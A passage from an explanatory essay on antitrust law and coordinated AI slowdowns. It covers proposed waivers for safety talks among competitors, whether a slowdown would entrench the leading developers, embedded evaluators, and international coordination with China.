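4. Public safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court did not accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

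An agreement to use the same test for hacking ability is therefore much safer legally than an agreement to postpone releases by three months, which resembles a limit on output. A shared test may improve everyone's products and leaves each company free to compete.

Companies can also legally slow down at the same time, provided each decides independently. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a group of paying subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that they had illegally coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming people who pay for it.

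The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and public support for the same idea is usually weak evidence of one. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators came close to a public bargain, but it concerned inspection and did not limit what either company could sell. The subscribers may also struggle to show a loss, since both companies released stronger models in November. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers will warn their clients against meeting to discuss a real slowdown.

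### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks without the talks creating legal risk. Governments would need to permit the talks but would not need to take part. The idea already had supporters in Congress, where senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

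Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Letting companies agree on release dates could stop use from moving to other providers, but it would also give a few large companies power over how fast customers get better products. A narrower exemption that only let them compare test results would do little to stop that movement, because each company could still release its model as soon as it liked.

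The administration has been hostile to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion, and thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse.

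Many specialists think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes them anonymously and gives no count, so the size of the majority is unknown.

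Several of the experts suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. Officials can issue and withdraw these letters more easily than Congress can change a statute. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to asking agencies to weigh safety against competition at all.

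In a letter, the Justice Department tells a company what it plans to do, but the letter does not stop private customers from suing, a limit that bears directly on the September lawsuit. An exemption passed by Congress could block such suits. Guidance therefore seems enough for sharing tests and incident reports, but companies that want to agree on a slowdown would have good reason to ask for an exemption.

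A US waiver would leave the same companies exposed to European competition law. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal safe harbour it has offered since then for standards agreed among competitors is for sustainability standards.

A law that orders every developer to slow down avoids most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey it are not making an agreement with one another. American stock exchanges likewise halt trading together under a common rule that regulators approved, so they do not have to negotiate each halt. One of the Chamber's experts also favoured regulation over an antitrust exemption, but for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make AI safe.

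### Would a slowdown protect the largest companies?

Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Whether that happens depends on which developers the rule slows.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a smaller rival and both normally advance at the same speed. If a rule halves only the leader's speed for a year, the leader makes six months' worth of progress and the rival makes twelve, so the rival catches up. If the rule halves both speeds, the distance between them stays the same, but the rival needs twelve months to cover it instead of six, so the leader's advantage in time doubles.

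Amodei's waiting period would mostly bind the leading companies, since it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, and that should help smaller rivals. His other rules could hurt them if they apply widely, because audits, evaluators and risk assessments take up a larger share of a small company's budget. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. It objects particularly to testing rules that could block the release of open models.

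Amodei's own argument gives some support to the suspicion. He wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For safety, that is the point of coordinating, because it removes the penalty for caution, but it also means that the companies now in front would stay there. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by exempting developers below a high capability threshold and using public funds for the inspections.

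### Who should be the referee?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks companies should not police themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

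He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If the developers or their investors pay salaries that match the industry's, the evaluators may hesitate to offend them. If the pay is much lower, the best evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports a related doubt from Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker, who observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

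Evaluators with a right to publish are still better than none, since a critical report could embarrass a company that broke a promise. In the payoff example, these evaluators raise the chance of detection even if they cannot impose a fine. Amodei's November principles partly answer Karpf's objection by making access compulsory and letting the government block a model. The principles don't settle who would pay, and under the White House accord each company chooses its own auditor unless a later law changes that.

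### China and models that are already public

Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the US could not pause because China would not. A purely American slowdown would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and their models are already popular with American customers. A waiting period can delay the next GPT or Claude, but every open-weight model already released, such as GLM-5.3, would remain available because no law can recall the copies people have downloaded.

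Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He also proposes several levels of international agreement, described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

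The US and China have taken a smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It could help each government learn of an accident, but neither can use it to verify whether the other has stopped training.

The AI Futures Project draws almost the opposite conclusion from competition with China. Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If they are right, a slowdown confined to democratic countries would either end too early or let China overtake them, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. They want the US to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government insisted on racing anyway, they would have the US resume, but as slowly as it could without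 losing the race.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks developers can build AI safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if they paused. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. A domestic slowdown might fit within the American lead if one or two years are enough, but not if safety takes ten.

An international agreement would have to solve the problem shown in the payoff table, but between governments that trust each other less than rival companies do. Inspectors would need access to the other country's data centres, which could expose military or commercial secrets, and the US would give up some of its lead. Both governments would also have to control developers who release open weights, since a single release could put a capability beyond either government's control. The agreement could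 still be in both countries' interests if each believed that an unrestrained race might end in a disaster neither would survive, but that belief is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead.
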